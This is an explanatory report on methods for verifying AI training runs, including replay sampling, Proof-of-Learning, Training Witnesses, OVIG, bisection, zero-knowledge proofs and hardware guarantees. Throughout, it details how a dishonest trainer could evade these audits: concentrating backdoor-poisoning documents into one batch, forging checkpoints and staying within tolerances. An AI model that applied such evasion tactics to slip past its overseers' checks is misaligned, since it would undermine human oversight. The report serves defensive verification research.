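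A complete evaluation record should also list who had access to the questions before the test, because some developers may be able to see questions that others can't. For example, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems.

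## Can a verifier check training by re-running only parts of it?

A verifier that lacks the resources to repeat a whole training run can re-run a small random sample of its steps. The trainer keeps a training transcript, the ordered record of the run's batches, settings and checkpoints, and gives the verifier a digest of it as a commitment. The verifier chooses which steps to check only after receiving the digest. For each chosen step, the trainer supplies the data and the preceding checkpoint, and the verifier re-runs the step. If the result doesn't match the transcript, the verifier rejects the run.

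The trainer has to commit to a sealed transcript of the run before the steps to be checked are chosen. A trainer who knew the steps in advance could run those honestly and invent the rest. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes choosing them with a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. The first number published after the trainer seals the transcript determines the sample, so neither side can influence it. The paper's working prototype is simpler and draws its own random numbers after the transcript is sealed.

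### The odds of catching a false step

Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability *p*, and *k* of the steps are false, meaning that the transcript misreports what happened in them. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the choices are independent, all *k* escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| False steps | Checking 0.1% | Checking 1% | Checking 10% |
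|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 460 | 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run. In the largest K2-Horizon run, 460 false steps would be about 0.1% of the 450,000 steps, and a verifier who checked 1% of the run would almost certainly find at least one of them. But if only one step is false, the verifier has to check 99% of the run to have a 99% chance of finding it.

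If the verifier instead picks exactly *s* of *N* steps, the chance is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Xia and colleagues give the example of checking 10 steps out of 200. The verifier would catch one false step 5% of the time, five 22.8% of the time and ten 40.9% of the time, close to what the simpler formula gives.

*k* is easy to overestimate because one false step can affect every later checkpoint. If a trainer secretly alters the parameters at step 1,000 and then trains honestly, the alteration counts as only one false step. Each later step follows correctly from the one before, so replaying those steps won't reveal the alteration.

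Checkpoints also limit the sampling, because a replay has to start from one. The K2-Horizon team usually kept one checkpoint per 5,000 steps, so a random 1% of the steps would include about 50 in each gap between checkpoints, and reaching them all would mean repeating nearly the whole run. A verifier would do better to pick a few gaps and replay each one in full. Then *k* is the number of gaps that contain a false step, so a hundred false steps in a row would probably fall in one gap and count only once.

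### A few poisoned documents

Replay is good at catching trainers who skip much of the work or use a different dataset, since both produce thousands of false steps. Backdoors are harder to catch. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as models get larger. Donaghy and colleagues cite this result to argue that earlier methods of checking training could miss a backdoor.

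Suppose an attacker needs 250 undeclared documents to plant a backdoor, and the verifier checks 1% of the steps. If the attacker puts each document in a different step, the verifier has a 92% chance of catching at least one. With 25 documents in each of ten steps, the chance falls to about 10%, and with all 250 in one step, it is 1%. All 250 would easily fit in one step, because a K2-Horizon batch holds about 4,096 long passages. Packing the documents together might weaken the backdoor, but a verifier can't count on that.

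Like a signed record, a replay can't reveal poisoned documents that the trainer has declared as part of the dataset. Finding them requires examining the data itself. Xia and colleagues put this attack outside the scope of their system.

### Proof-of-Learning and its forgers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replay protocol for neural networks. It was meant to let the creator of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to let a company that outsourced training to other people's computers check the results.

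The trainer saves the parameters at regular intervals and records the settings, the examples in each batch and digests of those examples. The trainer then encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier carries out these checks:

1. If training started from random parameters, a statistical test compares them with the distribution the trainer claims to have used. If it started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
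2. The verifier measures how far the parameters moved between each pair of neighboring checkpoints.
3. For each pass through the data, the verifier re-runs the few intervals with the largest movements.
4. The verifier accepts an interval if the new parameters are within a set distance of the recorded ones.

Checking the initial weights stops a thief from fine-tuning a stolen model for a few steps and claiming that the stolen weights were a very lucky random initialization.

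Jia and colleagues allowed a tolerance because honest reruns differ slightly. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance has to be larger than the ordinary error in reproducing an interval, but far smaller than the distance between models trained separately with different random choices.

The security argument was that an attacker who has only the finished model would have to run training backward to find a path to it, and that this takes at least as much work as training. But a forger doesn't need to find the real path. Other researchers built fake transcripts by inventing checkpoints and then crafting training examples whose updates led from one to the next. Replaying such a transcript succeeds because the crafted examples really do produce the invented checkpoints.

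The choice of intervals was also predictable. Since the verifier re-runs only the intervals in which the weights moved most, a forger can keep the movement small in the false ones. The distance test is also weak because it reduces millions of differences to a single number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints could fall within the tolerance.

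A verifier can detect some forgeries with little compute and no replay. For example, a forger might fill a gap in the record by copying an earlier series of genuine checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a test that compares each checkpoint with the one from exactly one pass through the data earlier, because genuine training never produces the same checkpoint twice. The test wouldn't work as it stands for a language model trained on most of its data only once.

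### Snapshots taken by the chips

Even an unforgeable transcript covers only the run that the developer chooses to disclose. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold in memory. Inspectors could later retrieve these snapshots and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each one. They could detect a secret run because its snapshots would match no declared run, provided they know where the chips are and can trust the chips' built-in software.

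The scheme depends on a reliable way to check transcripts. Shavit defined this problem but did not solve it, according to a later paper he co-wrote. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) work on one part of it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*. They ask how a trainer can prove which examples produced a model, and call this problem Proof-of-Training-Data.

### Seeds that depend on the data

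To stop forgers from inventing examples, Choi and colleagues make the random seed depend on the dataset. The trainer computes

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

where H is a hash function, the *d*s are the training examples, ∘ means joining one value to the next, and *r* is a number that the trainer can change to run several experiments on the same data. The seed *s* determines both the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

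To craft an example that pushes the model toward a chosen checkpoint, a forger needs to know the model's parameters when it trains on that example. But changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of all the examples. The forger would have to start again and would face the same problem.

### Traces of recent reading

Choi and colleagues also found a way to test every checkpoint without retraining. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. They measure this with

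*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on *d*)

for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*. If the transcript is true, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model read *d*, then gradually decline. If the trainer made the checkpoint up, the jump will probably be missing.

The same measurements give a rough upper limit on how much data the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the value below which 10% of the held-out examples' jumps fall. If the model trained on all the declared examples, very few of their jumps should fall below that value. If 2% of them do, the trainer probably skipped no more than 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of that segment. The real figure may be much lower, so a high estimate is only a reason to retrain the segment to check.

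These tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, assuming the verifier samples 1% of the data in each segment and calculating the loss on an example takes a third as much compute as training on it. That figure excludes retraining suspicious segments, which the verifier sometimes has to do to get a firm answer.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. In one simulated attack, they joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another. The parameters jumped at the join, and the model showed no memorization of the data it had supposedly been trained on before that point. They then tried to hide a jump by inserting interpolated checkpoints between two real ones. The loss curve looked normal, but the inserted checkpoints showed no sign of recent training. The tests could also distinguish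 an honest segment from one with 5% of its data missing.

Secretly added data is much harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, adding 50% more data to a segment didn't change the memory test's result. But the parameters moved farther than usual, as they also did when the team added only 5% more data of a different kind, computer code. Smaller additions to a few segments could go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors or copyright violations.

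The method also requires the full dataset before training starts, so that the trainer can compute the seed. This rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. A verifier could use the method for most of K2-Horizon's pre-training but not for the five specialist copies.

### Should the verifier look where the numbers are odd?

Jia and colleagues focused their checks on large updates, and Choi and colleagues use several warning signs to choose which segments to retrain. Xia and colleagues tested how much time this kind of targeting saves. Their system ranks steps by the change in loss and the size of the update, both of which the trainer reports. It runs about 80% of its checks on the 15% of steps with the most unusual values and chooses the steps for the remaining checks at random.

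Researchers planted faults in 100-step fine-tuning runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of picking a faulty step, then timed audits of those sizes on an honest run.

| Planted fault | Random checks needed | Targeted checks needed | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high, in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
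| Learning rate four times too high, in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped, in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates was among the most unusual 15% of steps, so most of the targeted checks re-ran the wrong steps. A real verifier also wouldn't know which fault to expect and couldn't calculate these numbers in advance, and a dishonest trainer could report smooth numbers. Targeting is a useful addition to random checks, but if a verifier relied on it alone, the trainer could work out which steps were unlikely to be checked.

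A separate test ran the whole procedure on a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the team planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update, all within 100 steps. The system drew ten steps at random to check. The first seven passed. At the eighth, the trainer had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave about 0.085, so the verifier rejected the run.

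The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training, even though the audit stopped early. It had to replay 34 steps to check eight, because it started each check from a saved checkpoint and sometimes also needed the previous step's loss. Auditing a long run could take a much smaller share of the training time, since the number of checks needn't grow with the length of the run.

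Xia and colleagues require exact agreement, which is realistic if the verifier has the same type of chip and software. They replayed 2,100 steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got identical bits every time. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 13–50% longer, depending on the length of the text, almost entirely because deterministic arithmetic is slower. Computing and storing the commitments added less than 1%.

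### Training Witnesses: moving the work to the trainer

In the protocols above, the verifier needs chips, data and checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shifts most of that burden to the trainer. A separate program, the prover, runs alongside training, replays a random 1% of the steps on the trainer's machine and writes a signed certificate. The verifier only checks the certificate, using one ordinary processor core and a small, constant amount of memory.

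For each training step, the prover does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer's state and the batch of data before the update.
2. The trainer's chips carry out the update, and the prover records fingerprints of the new parameters and optimizer state.
3. The prover computes a random number from these records and its own secret key. In about one step in 100, the number triggers a replay.
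4. In a replay, the prover restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, adds a digest of the previous one, and replaces its signing key with a new one.

The trainer can't know whether a step will be replayed until its records are complete. The digests link the records in a chain, so changing an old record would break every link after it. Each signing key works only once, so someone who steals today's key can't use it to rewrite yesterday's records. Because the prover replays a step while its inputs are still in memory, the trainer doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints.

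#### Fingerprints of a billion parameters

Computing a cryptographic digest of all of a large model's parameters after every step would be slow. The prover instead multiplies each parameter matrix *θ* by a fixed, much narrower matrix *Q* and computes a digest of the small result, *θQ*.

Suppose a row of *θ* has 1,000 numbers and *Q* reduces them to 10. A dishonest trainer who wants to change the row without changing the fingerprint has to satisfy 10 equations. Because *Q* comes from random values, these equations are almost certainly independent, so the trainer has to change at least 11 numbers in the row. This makes hidden changes easier to find by checking individual parameters.

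The verifier can also apply *Q* to the finished model and check that the certificate contains the result. This ties the certificate to one model, allowing for small numerical differences between chips.

The data records are more flexible than a Merkle tree of whole documents because the prover computes a simple hash of every run of *L* consecutive tokens in each batch, where *L* is fixed in advance. A newspaper could search the certificate for any passage of at least *L* tokens from an article, even if the developer had cut the article into pieces. If the certificate is sound and the search finds no match, the model didn't train on that passage. The search would still miss passages in which a few words had been changed.

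A trainer might also hide data in the training program instead of the batches, for instance by writing test answers into the code. The prover therefore extracts the compiled update program, measures its size and uses that exact version in every replay.

#### Results up to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter model, split across two Nvidia H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system adds the least overhead when chips spend much of their time waiting for each other, because it can copy data during the wait. Frontier runs use thousands of chips and models more than a hundred times as large, so the overhead may not be the same there.

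The team then had the trainer secretly substitute, add or remove training sequences. With 1% of the steps checked, the detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system was nearly certain to catch attacks of the size that earlier research had found effective. It also detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memory test had missed.

In all these tests, the altered sequences were spread evenly over the run, which makes detection much easier. If someone swapped one sequence in 10,000 in the largest K2-Horizon run, 184,320 sequences would be altered, assuming 4,096 per batch. They would affect about a third of all steps if spread evenly, and a check of 1% of steps would be certain to find some of them. If they were packed together, they would fill just 45 batches, and the same check would have a 36% chance of finding any.

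In another experiment, an attacker who knew *Q* tried to change how a finished model with 100 million parameters behaved on chosen text, without changing its fingerprint or its ordinary behavior. The fingerprint revealed the tampering in every altered model that the researchers plotted.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the experiments suggest. If a false update leaves the fingerprint unchanged, the proof relies on comparing one randomly chosen parameter during a replay. If the update changes 5% of the parameters and each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching it is 1% × 5%, or 0.05% per step. Over 100 such steps, that comes to about 5%, instead of the 63% it would be if every replay caught a false update. Designing such updates may be very difficult, and ordinary training on undeclared data wouldn't produce them, but the proof doesn't rule them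 out.

#### A program the trainer must not crack

The prover runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate its code to keep the trainer from finding the secret keys inside or learning to imitate it. They assume that the trainer can't forge the prover's behavior, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the certificate. If that assumption fails, the trainer can sign a certificate for a run that never happened, and a verifier couldn't detect the forgery from the certificate.

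The protection has had little testing. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false certificate. The agent failed after eight hours. They didn't commission a professional security audit and don't claim the obfuscation is fully secure. A trainer with a valuable model to hide could spend months on the attack and hire specialists. Part of the prover also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their defenses there "best-effort". Replacing the obfuscation with cryptographic proofs would remove much of this risk but make the system slower.

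The verifier also needs the model's full starting state, because a trainer could hide undeclared learning in it. Checking that state is simple when training starts from random numbers. For fine-tuning, the verifier has to know where the original model came from.

Finally, a trainer mustn't be able to keep trying until a dishonest run passes. Liu and Sharma argue that this is impractical because checking 1% of the steps would force a cheat to train about 100 times on average. By the sampling formula, the average number of attempts is

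1 / (1 − *p*)^*k*

which comes to about 100 only for 460 false steps. For 100 false steps it is 2.7, and for a single one it is barely more than 1. The protection really comes from another of their rules: the verifier registers each attempt in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure. That could be awkward for honest developers. The K2-Horizon team went back to earlier checkpoints dozens of times, and a practical system would have to tell such a rollback from an attempt to escape a failed check.

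### How much rounding error to allow

Exact replay fails if the verifier has different chips and ordinary software, because the rounding differs. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows a tolerance, as Proof-of-Learning did, but sets it more carefully. The system is for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model.

Before the job begins, the company or a third party runs a short stretch of the declared training on several kinds of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. These differences set the limit on how much variation can be attributed to rounding error when the training is done as declared. Su and colleagues compare gradients because later operations, such as limiting the size of an update, can shrink a discrepancy before it reaches the parameters.

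They also compare the whole spread of differences instead of a single distance. Suppose a trainer makes a large change to only one gradient value in 500. The average difference might look like ordinary rounding error, but if the verifier sorts the differences by size, the largest 0.2% will stand out.

In OVIG, the trainer commits to the results, and a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of training. In tests on language, image and diffusion models, OVIG rejected every attempt to skip part of a batch, reuse old updates, lower the precision or tamper with the data. In another test, an attacker who knew the boundary for accepting results stayed inside it while pushing the model toward chosen wrong answers. This attack never succeeded against OVIG, but it beat Proof-of-Learning, Proof-of-Training-Data and one other method in at least one setting each.

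A tolerance occasionally rejects honest work. Su and colleagues saw false rejections less than 0.5% of the time with a fixed setup, and up to 1.1% of the time when they reused a boundary for other data, settings or chips. If each stretch had a 0.5% chance of false rejection, an honest trainer would fail an audit of 20 stretches almost 10% of the time. At 0.055%, the average rate across the reuse tests, the trainer would fail about 1% of the time.

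OVIG can save its evidence at widely spaced steps. For one language model, saving it every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996. Overall, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of setting the boundary.

The protocol is "optimistic", which means that the client accepts the result unless a check fails. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it if the committee finds a false step. Whether this deters cheating depends on the odds. If the chance of being caught is *c* and a successful cheat is worth *g* to the trainer, the deposit has to exceed

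*g*(1 − *c*) / *c*

A deposit of 0.6 times the gain from cheating is enough to deter it when the chance of being caught is 63%, but the deposit must be 99 times the gain when the chance is 1%. Deposits are therefore a sensible defense against providers who skip work to save money, but a poor one against someone who wants a backdoor in a hospital's model and values it far more than the fee. Su and colleagues also assume that most committee members are honest, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer's state from their scope.

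### Finding one false step in a million

Random checks are inefficient at finding a single false step, but comparing two complete runs of the same job can locate it quickly. Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, uses this approach in Verde (Arun and colleagues, 2025), where two trainers each run the job and a referee intervenes only if their results differ.

Suppose the job has a million steps. The trainers agree on the starting parameters and disagree on the final ones, so there must be a step where they first part ways. The referee asks both for their digest at step 500,000. If the digests match, the split comes later, and the next question is about step 750,000. If they don't match, it comes earlier, and the next question is about step 250,000. Each answer halves the remaining range, and since

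2²⁰ = 1,048,576

about 20 rounds are enough to find the step. The referee then re-executes that one step from the state both trainers accept and sees which of them was wrong. This kind of search is called bisection.

Bisection reliably finds tampering confined to a single training step, where sampling is weakest. If an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents into one of a million batches, a verifier who checks 1% of the steps will probably miss them. But an honest second trainer would end with different parameters, and the referee would trace the difference to that batch in 20 rounds of bisection.

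Both trainers' machines have to produce bit-identical results, so Verde uses RepOps, the same slow software used for Open-1B. The second run adds more to the cost than the slow software does. A company fine-tuning a small model could hire two providers for little money, but a frontier developer would have to double its training budget. The referee also can't detect a problem if the two trainers collude or use the same faulty code.

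### When nobody kept the records

If no transcript exists, a verifier can still test the finished model for signs of its origin. Liu and Sharma cite two recent methods that look for statistical traces that training leaves in a model.

Independence tests check whether two models share an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues published one for language models in 2025. It works because the internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. If two companies started from separate random numbers, unit 17 in one model should be no more like unit 17 in the other than like any other unit there. But if one company fine-tuned the other's model, most units will still resemble their counterparts.

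To see whether a resemblance could be chance, the verifier can shuffle one model's units at random 999 times and measure the similarity each time. If the models were independent, the original order would score higher than every shuffle with probability 1 in 1,000. A company trying to hide the copying could shuffle the units itself, so a robust test has to match them up again first.

The other method looks for traces of the order in which a model read its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether one model descends from another. Suppose a developer recorded its data order and suspects that a competitor's product is a copy of its model. The developer checks whether the product predicts passages from late in the developer's training run slightly better than earlier ones. Since the order was random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

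Even a tiny effect can count as evidence, because the developer can test so many passages. With 100,000 passages, a correlation of about 0.006 between a passage's position in training and how well the model predicts it is significant at the 95% level. The effect's small size may explain why Pythia's developers found no link between a passage's position and whether the model could recite it, since a model can predict recent text very slightly better without being able to repeat it word for word.

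These tests could refute a company's claim that it trained a model from scratch, but they provide little information about how the training went. A match doesn't show which undeclared documents the company added later. If there is no match, the model may still descend from one that the verifier has never seen.

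## Can training be verified without revealing the model or the data?

To replay a training step, a verifier needs the batch of data, the checkpoint from before the step and the exact settings. These are what a developer most wants to keep secret. Anyone who obtains a full checkpoint can use the model or continue training it. The problem is worse between states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn that rivals who opened their records to each other could pass on technology and intensify the race between them.

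Researchers have proposed three main ways to check a run without revealing the model or the data. The trainer can supply a cryptographic proof about files that stay secret, a protected chip can sign a report on what it computed, or computers in a sealed room can repeat part of the run and release only a verdict.

### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For one training step, the trainer publishes a digest of the parameters before the step, a digest of the parameters after it, and the root of a Merkle tree of the dataset. It then proves this statement:

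*I know parameters W, a batch B from the dataset and new parameters W′ that match the published digests, and the declared update turns W and B into W′.*

The verifier sees none of these files. If each step starts from the digest the previous step ended with, the proofs form a chain from the starting parameters to the finished model.

To make such a proof, software translates the calculation into a long list of equations between whole numbers, called constraints. Changing the result would make at least one of them false. The verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but the trainer must process every constraint, and training a language model involves an enormous number of them.

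*zkDL* (2023) describes a proof system built for training that took less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 examples. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 2,300 times as many parameters for each token, and its batches held 33.6 million tokens. If proving time grew in proportion to both, proving a single step would take up to 38 years on the same hardware. zkDL compresses the proof across a whole batch, so the growth may be slower, but the K2-Horizon run had 450,000 steps to prove.

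Rounding causes another difficulty. Suppose a trainer claims that *C* is the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*. A verifier can avoid repeating the multiplication by choosing a random column of numbers, *r*, and checking whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this shortcut, called Freivalds' algorithm, needs about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion. But it requires exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, and the two sides add numbers in different orders, so an honestly computed result could fail the check. Earlier proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one GPUs normally carry out.

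### A design for frontier pre-training

Two well-known studies judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for frontier training: Shavit's 2023 paper on catching secret runs, and a 2025 survey of verification methods by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which cited an overhead of about 500,000 times. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, accepted these assessments of existing systems but argued that a different design could avoid most of the cost. It works like this:

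1. Before training, the trainer writes a specification of one complete step, including the model's layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the seed that shuffles the data. It publishes a digest that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting parameters, and keeps the specification itself secret.
2. During training, the GPUs compute digests of six intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the trainer publishes them in a chain.
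3. A device on the network computes digests of the messages that pass between machines. Ideally the auditor owns this device, but early versions could use network cards with signed software.
4. The trainer stores the parameters from recent steps. For a model with 405 billion parameters, 100 steps take up 81 TB.
5. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and values to check.
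6. The trainer repeats those calculations on its own GPUs and gives the results to a proof program. The program confirms that they match the digests, recalculates a sample of them with the GPU's own rounding, and produces a proof of about 200 KB.

Without the network device, a trainer could publish consistent digests for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore has to trust some hardware as well as the mathematics.

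Most of the savings come from checking only some of the numbers. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. For a typical matrix product in the 405-billion-parameter model, a full check would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, or roughly 14 hours on 1,024 GPUs at the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. Checking 4,605 random entries instead would take about seven seconds. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be

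0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

A single altered entry among the 33 million in that product would almost always go undetected, though, just as random replay usually misses a single false step.

The trainer produces three kinds of proof. For the *genesis proof*, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves that one full step on them followed the specification. This ties the specification to a program that really runs. *Step proofs* cover randomly chosen parts of the run. An *ex-ante attestation* holds the trainer to a limit that it declared in advance. For a compute limit *L*, the proofs carry a running total:

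*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *f*(*t*), with *F*(*t*) ≤ *L*

where *f*(*t*) is the number of operations in step *t*. The trainer can't produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total over *L*.

### How solid are the estimates?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training would cost a single-digit percentage more, although their tables give a range of about 2–10%. The largest part is the slowdown from deterministic arithmetic, which they measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. The slowdown was 1.6% for passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for passages of 8,192. They allow another 0.5–1.5% for computing digests. This assumes faster code than the version they describe, which has an overhead of 1.6–3.3%.

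These figures apply when each GPU handles whole layers. Frontier developers usually also split layers among the GPUs in a machine. The deterministic settings available for this reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%. The group proposes new software to avoid the loss but hasn't built it yet.

For a $100 million training run, proofs for about 10,600 checks, ten of them covering a full step, would cost roughly $326,000, but this estimate is based on only 2,048 tokens. A K2-Horizon batch was about 16,000 times as large, so a "full step" proof at that price would cover only a small part of a real step.

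Nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Doing so is one of 13 open problems in the paper. The group aims to do it for a model with at least 1 million parameters, and would have to redesign the protocol if this proved impossible. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, so in its present form it couldn't cover the largest K2-Horizon model at all. These gaps make the estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept, or mid-2029, seem optimistic.

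Slow proofs may be useful sooner for checking how companies use finished models, because each job is much smaller. The existing system zkLLM can prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on one GPU. A hundred GPUs could make about 11,000 such proofs a day. If the auditor chose the requests at random and every proof passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules.

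### Verifiable fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is easier to prove than pre-training because the trainer often trains only a small addition to the model. In a common method called LoRA, the original matrix *W* stays fixed, the trainer adjusts two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

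*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof system for fine-tuning. The trainer commits to the dataset and to a list of rules covering the data's sources and licenses, the training settings, and any quotas, such as a maximum share of examples in one language. The trainer then proves, without having to reveal the batches, that each batch came from the dataset and that each update followed the rules. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

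The group reports that each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, with 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. The final proof was 4–6 MB, and a verifier could check it in under 200 milliseconds. Because the proof covers every step, a trainer couldn't slip undeclared data into any of them, as it might if the verifier checked only a sample of steps.

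This system proves a simplified calculation, which uses fixed-point numbers instead of floating-point ones and approximates some functions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%. The proof also starts from a public model and does not cover how that model was trained. All the performance figures are the group's own, and much of the paper's survey of earlier work concerns Wi-Fi sensing, which has little to do with the topic, so it would be wise to wait for an independent test before relying on the figures.

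### Chips that sign a report

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can sign a report of which program it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key. When a training program starts, the chip computes a digest of the program and shields the program's memory from the machine's owner. The program trains the model and computes digests of the data and the trained model, and the chip signs all three digests. A verifier can then confirm that an approved program trained this model on this dataset, without seeing the model or the data.

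The chip runs the training program directly, so nobody has to translate each multiplication into dozens of constraints. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's defenses and the approved program.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, worked with the company Mithril Security on a demonstration of hardware-backed training records (Aguirre and Millet, 2024). They aimed to produce a certificate that ties a finished model to its training code and data.

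Large runs are harder to protect because they involve thousands of chips. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that the protected modes of GPUs didn't yet support jobs that run on several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. More than a year later, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's protected mode still lacked the speed and the interface to compute digests of all the traffic between GPUs in a machine.

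### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign it.

To verify a compute limit, the guarantee processors in a cluster would each record how much work their chips did for the run. They would then exchange signed, encrypted records and produce one joint statement, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* operations". Outsiders wouldn't learn the exact total or anything else about the model.

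If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and any other secrets inside. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Governments could also have the processors enforce rules, for instance by blocking a very large training job unless several states had approved it. They could change the rules through regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed an update would stop working.

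A device like this could cover many future rules without a new inspection system for each. But it is still a proposal, and its developers think strong physical security and good verification software could take several years to develop. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favor a rival approach, estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. Early flexHEGs might instead adapt existing network cards and use locks, seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. They would be quicker to build but easier to defeat.

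FlexHEGs also can't detect what people do with a result. If a model finds a security flaw, the processor can't determine whether the user plans to repair it or exploit it.

### Would a rival state trust the chip?

A company and its own regulator might both accept a chip from a well-known manufacturer, but the United States and China probably wouldn't accept each other's chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a July 2026 working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the field should largely stop trying to build advanced chips that rival states can both trust.

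One reason is that sabotage can be very hard to detect. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a weakness by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope might not reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

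Petrie and colleagues anticipate some of this and want the whole flexHEG design to be public, with international monitoring of the factories and destructive testing of randomly chosen devices. These measures would make sabotage riskier, but testing more chips won't help much if inspectors can't recognize a sabotaged one under a microscope. The objection is therefore strong for treaties between rivals but much weaker for ordinary audits within one country.

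### Following one request through the network taps

Cankaya proposes a system in which each side needs to trust only its own computers. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The proposal puts taps on the cables into and out of a group of AI machines, and it calls the owner of the machines the prover. His main example follows a customer's request to a finished model:

1. The request enters through a tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way, mixed with other traffic.
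2. The tap computes digests of small groups of data packets. It doesn't know which packets belong to the request.
3. An optical splitter sends the digests to both the prover and the verifier. On the way, the prover's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself.
4. The prover computes the same digests from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent out nothing else. It keeps the traffic and a list of what each part of it was.
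5. Later, the verifier picks some digests at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the prover's facility.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic, along with the model and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
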